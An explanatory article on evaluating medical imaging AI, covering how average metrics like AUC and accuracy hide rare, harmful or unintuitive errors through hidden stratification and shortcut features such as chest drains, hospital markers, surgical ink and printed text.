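# Evaluating AI systems whose rare failures are alien to human intuition

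## What makes a failure rare, catastrophic and alien?

AI systems trained on large collections of diagnosed x-rays and scans match or beat specialist doctors on average in many published tests. An average shows only how often a system errs, but evaluating it also means finding out which patients it errs on and how much the errors harm them. A system with an excellent average can still fail badly on a small group of patients, sometimes on cases that any doctor would find easy.

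In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a model that looks for fractures at the top of the thigh bone. The model found more fractures and raised fewer false alarms than any doctor in the test. But it also missed a fracture in which the bone had plainly shifted out of place, the kind of mistake the researchers called an "inhuman error".

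Someone who sets an exam for junior doctors knows roughly which X-rays are hard. She can fill the exam with faint fractures and assume that a candidate who spots those will also spot the obvious ones. That assumption was wrong for this model, and nobody would have thought to fill a test with obvious fractures to check it. The researchers pointed out that this one error also reveals little about its cause.

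### Three separate properties

People often conflate three complaints about such errors. An error is rare if few cases produce it, catastrophic if each occurrence does great harm, and alien if competent people find the case easy or would not anticipate the error's cause.

Safety engineering already rates the frequency and severity of failures on separate scales, and a failure can have any combination of the two ratings. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts these scales into a procedure for finding errors in medical AI. In its hip fracture example, severity runs from 1 (no injury, no intervention needed) to 4 (catastrophic, with possible injury or death), and occurrence runs from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day).

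A false alarm on a hip deformed by Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone, is rare but neither catastrophic nor alien. Only six of the 400 films in the Adelaide test showed bones or joints that abnormal. A radiologist would expect trouble with them because the usual landmarks are out of place, and the false alarm would probably lead to another scan or a short, needless admission.

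Faint fractures are catastrophic to miss, but they are not especially rare or at all alien. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first x-ray, and around a third of those who have further imaging turn out to have a fracture. Delay can mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death. Doctors order the second scan because they know that the first can miss a fracture and that delay is dangerous.

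A failure can be alien without being rare or catastrophic. Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and Liu and colleagues mention that a system might learn to detect the ink instead of the cancer. If it flagged harmless moles because they were circled, this would happen often in a clinic that marks every mole, and the result would usually be a biopsy that finds nothing. But few dermatologists would have guessed the reason. Liu and colleagues would count even a correct answer as an error if it clearly rested on a cue like this, because the same flawed process is likely to go wrong later.

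Unlike a failure's frequency or severity, its alienness depends on what people know. Once someone has published the finding about ink, a hospital can test for it. A single error differs from a failure mode, which is a pattern of errors that recurs under recognisable conditions. People can plan around a failure mode once they have recognised those conditions. The displaced fracture in Adelaide was a single error, and nobody knows yet whether it belongs to a failure mode.

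There are reasons why rarity, severity and strangeness get grouped together. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that serious disease tends to be less common than mild disease, so the cases where errors do the most harm are often also scarce. There is also some reason to expect machine errors to look strange. Liu and colleagues attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, which occur because the sign is subtle, the reader does not search the whole image, or finding one abnormality makes the reader less likely to find a second. Software does not stop searching halfway, so equally accurate humans and machines should err on different images. This is an inference from how each reads images, and only a case-by-case comparison can show how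 different the errors are.

### How an imaging model is built and tested

Developers begin with images and *labels*, the diagnoses that the model should learn to reproduce. The Adelaide team labelled its test x-rays using x-ray reports, later CT and MRI scans, and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 585 of the 640 fractures, so a fracture label seldom depended on one person's reading of one x-ray.

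The *training set* is the part of the data the model learns from. Here it contained 45,786 hip images, 4,861 of them with fractures, and training adjusted a neural network until its outputs agreed with the labels. The *test set* is a part the model has never seen. The team set aside 4,577 images for it and made sure no patient appeared in both sets, since a model could otherwise do well by recognising a particular person's hip.

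The model gives each new image a *score*, and a higher score means a fracture is more likely. Someone then has to choose an *operating point*, the lowest score that counts as a positive finding. The Adelaide team chose 0.62. The following table converts the model's results at that setting, on test films with the hospital's usual mix of patients, into counts for 1,000 patients, assuming one hip per patient and whole-number counts.

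| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the hip | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Model clears the hip | 8 | 852 | 860 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of patients who have the condition, 140 in 1,000, or 14%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, 132 of 140, or about 94%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, 852 of 860, or 99%. *Accuracy* is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, 984 in 1,000.

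All of these except prevalence change when the operating point moves. Lowering it catches more fractures but raises more false alarms. The *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the model across every operating point. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The 140 fractures and 860 sound hips in the table make 120,400 pairs. The model's AUC was 0.994, so it would put about 720 of those pairs in the wrong order.

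To compare a model with people, researchers run a *reader study*, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images and researchers score their answers against the reference diagnosis. The Adelaide set had 200 hips with fractures and 200 without, a far higher proportion of fractures than in the emergency department, because busy doctors will only read a limited number of images. The main comparison was with five radiologists, whose AUC was 0.969. That figure depends partly on how uncertain answers are scored. Readers could answer that a fracture was likely but needed another scan, and the main analysis did not count this answer as detecting the fracture. When the researchers did count it, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, and the model still did better but by a much smaller margin.

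*External validation* tests a system on patients from another place, period or setting. The Adelaide team did this with 81 hip images from Stanford. Internal validation uses new patients from the original population, so it cannot show what happens when the scanners, patients or staff habits change.

### Why errors of equal number do unequal harm

The table contains eight missed fractures and eight false alarms, which all count equally toward accuracy. A second model with no missed fractures and sixteen false alarms would also be 98.4% accurate, and so would a third with sixteen missed fractures and no false alarms. A program that labelled every hip as unfractured would be 86% accurate.

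AUC has a related limitation. Each fracture is in 860 of the pairs, so each contributes 1/140 of the total, whether it is a hairline crack or a bone in two pieces. If a model ranked one badly displaced fracture below every sound hip and ranked everything else perfectly, its AUC would be 0.993, practically the same as the real model's and well above the radiologists'.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give another example, from a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, although the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extreme risk. They still recommend reporting AUC, which measures how well a model separates the sick from the healthy, and do not think it is misleading. But they object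 to treating any particular AUC as proof that a model is useful, because AUC does not account for the harm that different errors cause.

Those harms are rarely equal. Doctors who use the ovarian model often operate more extensively once the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to 9 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold between 5% and 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold means accepting up to 1.5.

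Patients can give even more weight to missed disease. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan, one of which found more disease but raised more false alarms. The median participant would accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one extra cancer, and six to find one extra polyp, a growth that may later turn cancerous. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the choices were hypothetical, more than a third of the patients would accept any number of false alarms offered for a cancer, and the design allowed much larger ratios for cancers than for polyps. Even so, the results are hard to read as support for weighting all errors equally.

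A better tally multiplies errors by their costs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a measure called expected cost, which adds up the share of patients with missed disease and the share with false alarms after weighting each by its cost. The same sum works for finer divisions. Split the patients into *subclasses*, groups within one label that differ in appearance or consequence, and number them with *k*:

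**Expected harm = Σₖ (pₖ × eₖ × cₖ)**

Here *p* is the subclass's prevalence among all patients, *e* is the model's error rate within it, and *c* is the harm from one such error.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and missing an ordinary fracture does 9, but ten of the 140 fractures are dangerous and missing one of those does 200. If all eight missed fractures are ordinary, the total harm per 1,000 patients, including eight false alarms, is 8 + 72 = 80. If four of the eight are dangerous, the total is 8 + 36 + 800 = 844. The harm is more than ten times greater in the second case, although sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are the same.

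The calculation can also give a reassuring result. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model that sorts limb x-rays into normal and abnormal. It did poorly on worn joints, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.91 overall, and worn joints made up 43% of the abnormal cases. They judged this unlikely to matter clinically because the condition is seldom urgent or unexpected, so *c* was small even though *p* and *e* were large.

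Rare subclasses have a small *p* and catastrophic errors a large *c*. Alienness is not a factor in the formula, but it affects which subclasses people think to list. If nobody suspects that the model finds a group of cases difficult, nobody labels the group or measures its error rate, and its harm is hidden in the average for a larger group. Such unlabelled groups, where performance differs from the average, are called *hidden stratification*. The formula also counts each error as if no one caught it. In a hospital, a doctor usually sees the output too, and how many errors get through depends on whether her trust is *calibrated*, meaning that she relies on the system about as much as is warranted for the kind of case in front of her.

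### Why the evidence comes from imaging

Most medical AI is imaging AI. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those authorised in the last three years. The usual explanations are that hospitals digitised their images early, large annotated collections exist, and the tasks are well defined.

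Medical imaging is a good place to study strange errors because it combines three advantages that few other uses of AI offer together. A radiologist and a model can read the same film, so researchers can compare them case by case. Surgery or a later scan often reveals which was right. Medicine also has names for disease subtypes, which give investigators a list of subclasses to start from.

It is less clear how far the findings apply to other systems. The arithmetic of averaging errors and weighting them by their harm applies to any system that sorts cases. The error rates do not transfer, because they belong to particular models, and the Adelaide network dates from 2017. Systems that generate text pose a deeper problem, because the hip model takes one kind of image and answers one question. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI.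 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists what the agency thinks may set these devices apart: open-ended inputs, variable outputs, several subtasks in one device, and behaviour that changes as developers revise models and prompts. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes a passage in which the agency doubts that methods designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit them. There may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample.

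The FDA suggests one possible approach, a competency assessment loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. Exams for physicians can be short partly because examiners know which human skills go together. For example, someone who can read a faint fracture can also read an obvious one. The Adelaide model could read faint fractures but failed at least once to read an obvious one, so passing the same exam would be weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a physician.

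## How can a high average score hide a group of cases on which a model fails?

The label on a hip x-ray in a training set is usually just "fracture" or "no fracture", although fractures differ in where the bone broke, how far the pieces have moved and how easy the break is to see. A "lung cancer" label likewise covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this unlabelled variation hidden stratification, and argue that it can affect what a model learns, how well it appears to perform in testing and what happens to patients.

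Testing on new patients does not expose the problem by itself, because the test labels are as coarse as the training labels.

### How a subclass disappears into the average

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities in the subclasses:

**Overall sensitivity = Σₖ (wₖ × sₖ)**

Here *w* is the subclass's share of all patients with the disease, and *s* is the share of that subclass that the model finds. If *w* is small, *s* can be very low without lowering the total much.

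In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a doctor and an AI system that each find 95% of cancers. Short delays do little harm in most of the cancers, but 5% belong to an aggressive subtype in which any delay drastically shortens life. The table below adds illustrative numbers for 1,000 cancers.

| | Ordinary cancers found (of 950) | Aggressive cancers found (of 50) | Overall sensitivity |
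|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 901 (94.8%) | 49 (98%) | 95% |
| AI system | 930 (97.9%) | 20 (40%) | 95% |

For the AI system, the sum is 0.95 × 0.979 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.95. The system does better than the doctor on the ordinary cancers but misses 30 of the 50 aggressive ones, which most need prompt treatment. A model that found every ordinary cancer and no aggressive ones would still have a sensitivity of 95%, because a subclass can lower overall sensitivity by at most its share of the cases.

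Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon expect the doctor to do better on the aggressive cancers because doctors spend a disproportionate amount of time learning to recognise rare, dangerous disease, and they diagnose it on slight suspicion. Standard model training gives every missed cancer the same penalty, unless the developers weight particular errors by the harm they cause.

The Adelaide hip fracture model is a milder example with real data. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model's overall sensitivity was 98.1%, higher than the 94% given earlier, presumably because the operating point was lower. Sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures, which run through the narrow neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but, based on the published rates, accounted for roughly seven of the model's twelve misses.

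There were only 38 subtle fractures, so a sensitivity of 0.900 means about four misses. The differences in sensitivity were statistically significant at the chosen operating point, but the differences in AUC were not. The model appeared to handle obvious fractures well. Its sensitivity for severely displaced ones was 0.996, or about one miss in 228, so an investigator looking for weak subclasses would have overlooked the kind of strange error that a later audit found.

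An average can also hide failure on an entire diagnosis. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models that answer written questions about images, using 6,048 items from a public chest x-ray collection. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, identified none of the 432 collapsed lungs. For one film, Qwen gave a fluent anatomical explanation of why the lung was fully inflated. All four models are small by current standards, so the strongest systems may perform differently.

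### Which subclasses are at risk

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link poor performance on a subclass to four factors. The subclass may be rare, so the model has few examples to learn from. Its labels may be unreliable. The signs that distinguish it from healthy cases may be faint. Or it may lack a *shortcut feature* that most other cases have. A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but has no dependable link to the medical condition.

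The researchers tested the effects of rarity and bad labels in a controlled experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small, ordinary photographs. The images fall into 20 broad categories, each with five subclasses of equal size. Dolphins, for example, are one of five kinds of marine mammal. The researchers trained a network using only the broad category labels and measured its accuracy on each subclass. The worst subclass in a category was sometimes more than 30 percentage points below the category's average. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each category, the variance between subclasses fell by an average of 66%, so chance could not explain most of the spread.

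Next they damaged the training data for two subclasses, dolphins and mountains. The table gives the network's accuracy before and after.

| Change to the training data | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Remove 75% of the subclass | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| Mislabel 25% of the subclass | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

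Each subclass is a fifth of its category, so a 14-point fall in accuracy on dolphins should lower their category's accuracy by about 3 points, and a 19-point fall on mountains should lower their category's by about 4. The categories' accuracy actually fell by 4 and 5 points. A developer who tracked only category accuracy would see a slightly worse model and have no reason to suspect that it had become much worse at mountains.

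The medical datasets are harder to interpret because possible causes of failure occur together. In the limb x-rays, for example, the worn joints on which the model did poorly had both faint signs and poor labels. A radiologist's second reading found that the original labels had marked only 60% of these joints as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make labels worst for the conditions that matter least. That would make the poor labels less worrying, except for dangerous conditions that radiologists overlook.

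Models don't always fail on rare cases. Metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal limb x-rays, yet the model's AUC for them was 0.98, because metal is much denser than anything else in the image. Among the hip fractures, the model found a larger share (0.957) of a type below the main hip joint than of the more common cervical type, although there were only 29 cases of the former, too few for a firm conclusion, and 81 of the latter. A developer who checked only the smallest groups would have missed the worn joints, which were the largest abnormal group in their dataset.

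### The chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an x-ray.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained on 112,120 chest x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled which test x-rays showed a drain. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was correct 90% of the time in cases with a drain and 60% of the time in cases without.

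In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains. Patients with drains need the software least, because someone has already found and treated their collapsed lung. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, and finding it early is the main reason to have a detector. The expected harm from an error was therefore close to zero for most of the positive cases and very high for the rest. This mix reflected the patients with pneumothorax whom the hospital had x-rayed, so a regulator could easily have accepted the overall result as realistic.

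In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), Graf, Sitek and colleagues, mostly from IBM, tested software on the task such a detector is meant to do. They searched 20,000 past x-ray studies for cases in which the software detected a pneumothorax but no drain, and the radiologist's report did not mention a pneumothorax. A radiologist confirmed that nine of the 62 candidates were real cases that the original report had missed. A detector that depended on drains would be least useful in this search, because the search looks for cases without them.

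The exact size of the gap in the NIH data is uncertain. If every subclass is compared with the same negative films, AUCs average in the same way as sensitivities, and the overall figure should have been 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, rather than 0.87. The three figures probably came from groups that differed in some way.

Other teams have found gaps in the same direction. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) trained new networks on CheXpert, another public collection. Its test sets differed only in how many of the pneumothorax cases had drains, and none of the negative x-rays had one. Its figures do average correctly, with an AUC of 0.81 for an even mix of pneumothorax cases with and without drains. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), by a team from a Munich hospital and the manufacturer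 Siemens Healthineers, tested several models on 3,062 x-rays of patients lying on their backs.

| Study | Model | AUC with drain | AUC without drain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | CheXNet reproduction | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Graf and colleagues | CheXNet | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Graf and colleagues | Their own final system | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert network, CheXpert films | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
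| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert network, NIH films | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Rueckel and colleagues | Early prototype | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Rueckel and colleagues | Final prototype | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The cases without drains might be harder, so a gap does not prove that a model has learned to detect drains. Small untreated pneumothoraces are so faint that radiologists often miss them, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge. If this explains the gap, the model's failures would still be dangerous, but they would not be alien to human intuition.

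The Munich data suggest that this is not the full explanation. Among patients with one collapsed lung, the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of those with drains and 41% of those without. The untreated collapses were therefore no smaller, yet the early prototype did much worse on them. Rueckel and colleagues also found that its scores could not separate patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, even when the collapse was large. Faint signs alone would not explain why a model that could detect some large collapses failed to do so when the negative films contained drains.

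The problem has also appeared in a newer kind of model that writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which such a model wrongly reported a pneumothorax. When the researchers asked for its evidence, its answer was the chest drain. This is only one case, but the explanation at least gave a reader grounds to reject the diagnosis.

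### Listing subclasses or inspecting mistakes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare two ways people can look for hidden subclasses. In *schema completion*, experts decide before testing which subclasses matter and label them in the test set. In *error auditing*, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. The hip and limb results came from schema completion, and the chest drain result began with an audit.

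Schema completion can catch a failure on a rare subclass if someone lists that subclass and collects enough cases of it. A professional body could agree on a list once and apply it to every product. But the list can be endless. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still missed some important visual variations, such as marks drawn on the skin. New diseases and treatments can also make a list out of date.

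As a compromise, they propose testing only "subsets of concern", which are groups of cases that a model is likely to get wrong and where errors are dangerous. A developer would have to report how well a pneumothorax detector performs on patients without chest drains, or show that a fracture detector matches people on subtle fractures as well as obvious ones. If the test set contained too few of these cases, the developer would collect more of them specifically, which is cheaper than collecting thousands more cases at random.

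Labelling a known subclass need not take much expertise or computing time. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains in CheXpert for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. It found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The researchers used it to label the NIH collection and several others, accepting that some labels would be wrong. But the detector had to be trained on drain labels made by people, and someone had to know that drains mattered.

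Grouping cases by information already on file takes even less effort, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that important failures do not always follow those categories. Overlap between categories can also mislead. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a mammography model and adjusted for breast density, race and age together. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality, but density and race had no significant association with misses. A simple table of results by subgroup could have led developers to link the misses to the wrong characteristic.

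Error auditing doesn't require anyone to guess the subclass in advance. A list of pneumothorax types drawn from a textbook might well have omitted drains, because a drain is a treatment, not a form of the disease. But the auditor has to see what the mistakes have in common, and there have to be enough of them to show a pattern. In the cancer example, 30 of the AI system's 50 misses were aggressive cancers, which an auditor would probably notice. If only 2 of the 1,000 cancers had been aggressive and the model had missed both, they would be 2 of about 50 errors and would look like bad luck.

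The two methods work better together. An auditor can start with the known subsets of concern, then look for errors that fit none of them, and add any new pattern to the list for the next product. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping cases automatically, with mixed results. None of these methods will find a subclass that looks the same as the others on an image, even if its consequences for the patient differ.

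### Does detailed labelling solve the problem?

If coarse labels cause the trouble, developers could train on finer ones, in the hope that a network with separate outputs for drains and pneumothorax will learn to tell them apart. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained this way to detect 124 findings on chest x-rays, including drains.

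The test used 2,557 x-ray studies from Australian clinics and a public US collection. Three chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. They distinguished simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which the structures in the middle of the chest shift away from the affected side. The researchers counted a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 as clinically important and found none in any subgroup. The table gives the main AUCs, with the number of pneumothoraces in brackets.

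| | All studies | No drain | Patient not upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax | 0.981 (166) | 0.986 (65) | 0.968 (64) |
| Tension pneumothorax | 0.997 (49) | 0.998 (39) | 0.995 (19) |

Annalise.ai, the product's maker, funded the study, and nine of its eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of them was also among the three radiologists who labelled the films. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no competing interests. The test patients came from the same population as the training patients, so the study was not an external validation.

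Even with those reservations, this is good evidence that a model can detect untreated pneumothorax well. The AUC of 0.986 is far above CheXNet's 0.77 and has a narrow 95% confidence interval, from 0.979 to 0.992. Untreated pneumothorax is the dangerous case, so the product seems to have avoided the worst form of the problem.

It is less clear that the product had stopped using drains as a cue. Seah and colleagues calculated the AUC without drains by removing every film with a drain, including films that showed no pneumothorax. Their counts imply that there were at least 169 of these. A model that relied on drains would raise false alarms on these films, but they were only about 7% of the negative films, so even the overall AUC, which includes them, depends little on them. The average could therefore hide failures on a subclass of films without the disease, as well as on a subclass with it.

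*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax* (Hillis, Bizzo and Mercaldo, 2022) tested a later version of the product on x-rays from four US hospitals, also with company funding. The model's sensitivity was 94.3% and its specificity 92.0%, but on films with a drain its specificity was below 50%. The model may have been using the drain as a cue, or some of those patients may have had a pneumothorax that had since resolved. A false alarm about a patient who already has a drain usually does much less harm than a missed pneumothorax, so even if the shortcut remains, it is less harmful than it was in CheXNet.

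Seah and colleagues found the largest drop among patients who were not upright, the only subgroup in the study without its own label in training. They treat this as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* tested the same version of the product on 1,404 injured patients lying on their backs, with CT scans as the reference. The software was better than the radiologists at identifying pneumothorax but worse at identifying fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported on a study of four commercial products, including a later Annalise version, in which sensitivity was significantly lower for small pneumothoraces.

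Seah and colleagues also did not train a second model on coarse labels for comparison, so their study cannot show that the 124 labels made the difference. One of the networks that Graf and colleagues trained to detect pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.941 both with and without drains, even though they trained a separate network to detect drains. That test had only 39 cases without drains, but it suggests that detailed labels may not be necessary if the training data are good enough.

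Rueckel and colleagues instead had annotators outline the collapsed lung on every positive training image for their final prototype, to show the network where the disease was. The gap between cases with and without drains fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Some of that improvement may have come from other changes to the training data, which now included images from several hospitals. The researchers expect outlines to also reduce reliance on unknown cues, because annotators don't have to recognise the misleading feature, only the disease. So far they have tested this only with drains.

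## Why do models rely on cues that a doctor would ignore?

Chest drains are one of many shortcut features in medical images. X-rays also contain printed letters, metal markers and traces of the scanner, and some of these are more common in X-rays of sick patients. A radiologist ignores them because she knows how disease changes a lung, but a model has to learn which features matter from images and labels alone.

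### How training rewards a shortcut

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average *loss*, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. The loss depends on the network's score and the label, not on which part of the image produced the score, so a printed letter can reduce the loss as much as a shadow on the lung if it predicts the label just as well.

Suppose a hospital collects 500 x-rays with a disease and 500 without. Most of the sick patients stay in one ward, which prints a letter on its x-rays, so the letter appears on 400 of the diseased x-rays and 25 of the healthy ones. A rule that labels an x-ray diseased if it has the letter and healthy if it doesn't is right 875 times out of 1,000. A network can learn the letter quickly because it looks the same every time, whereas the disease looks different in each patient and may be faint.

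Once the network has learned the letter, it incurs little penalty on most films, so training pushes it less to learn anything else. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that calls this "gradient starvation", in which a feature that explains the labels early in training suppresses the others. The suppression need not be complete, because the 125 films on which the letter misleads still push the network to learn the disease, so a model can rely on both.

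The letter is just as common in a test set from the same collection, so the rule scores about 87.5% again. At a hospital that prints no letters, the same rule would clear every patient.

### Hospitals, ink and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest x-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Of these, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai x-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH x-rays together had an AUC of 0.931 on new x-rays from those two sources, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

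The extra performance came from comparing films across hospitals. More than 90% of the pneumonia films in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other films came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using the images, had an AUC of 0.861.

The researchers trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's emergency department films from its inpatient films. The researchers learned only after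 looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed.

A network can recognise a hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have done so. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

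| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on films from the same hospitals, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all, the model scored nearly the same in both places. The Indiana films included only 39 with pneumonia, so each AUC in the last column could be off by about 0.09 in either direction. The apparent decline in Indiana is therefore less certain than the rise at the original hospitals.

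A model whose score is inflated by a shortcut can still be better than the alternatives. The network trained on the natural mix of Mount Sinai and NIH films had a misleading AUC of 0.931 on films from those two hospitals. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, but networks trained on one hospital alone had 0.756 and 0.725 there, so a hospital in Indiana might still have preferred it.

Surgical ink, mentioned earlier as a possible shortcut, proved to be a real one. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a skin cancer network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink on the skin, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. The table converts their percentages into counts.

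| Pictures | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same, so the ink is the obvious explanation for the 41 extra false alarms. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 because ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as harmless moles, which left much of the ranking intact. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the damage. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than harmless moles did. The cropped pictures gave better results than the pictures that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed the surrounding skin, which may have contained other distractions.

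COVID-19 produced an extreme version of the problem. Early in the pandemic, x-rays of infected patients were scarce, and many developers took them from one collection and negative ones from another. This was as if the letter in the earlier example were on all 500 diseased films and none of the healthy ones, so a model using the shortcut would make no errors on the training films. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this type and audited them. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, reports that the models did well on new films from the original sources but that their accuracy fell by half on outside films. Performance also dropped for models trained on films from a single region, which the researchers had expected to be safer.

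To find the cues, the team then used *saliency maps*, which show the parts of an image that most influence a model's score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs and sometimes printed text or the corners of the film. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team also swapped the text between positive and negative films and found that the models' performance depended on it. Changing the network's design made little difference, but changing the data made a large one.

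Other groups found similar drops. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (Gichoya, 2020) tested the widely discussed COVID-Net model, which raised false alarms on 55.3% of films from CheXpert and 23.4% from another US collection. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), a model's AUC fell from 0.96 on films from its own source to 0.63 on films from a new one.

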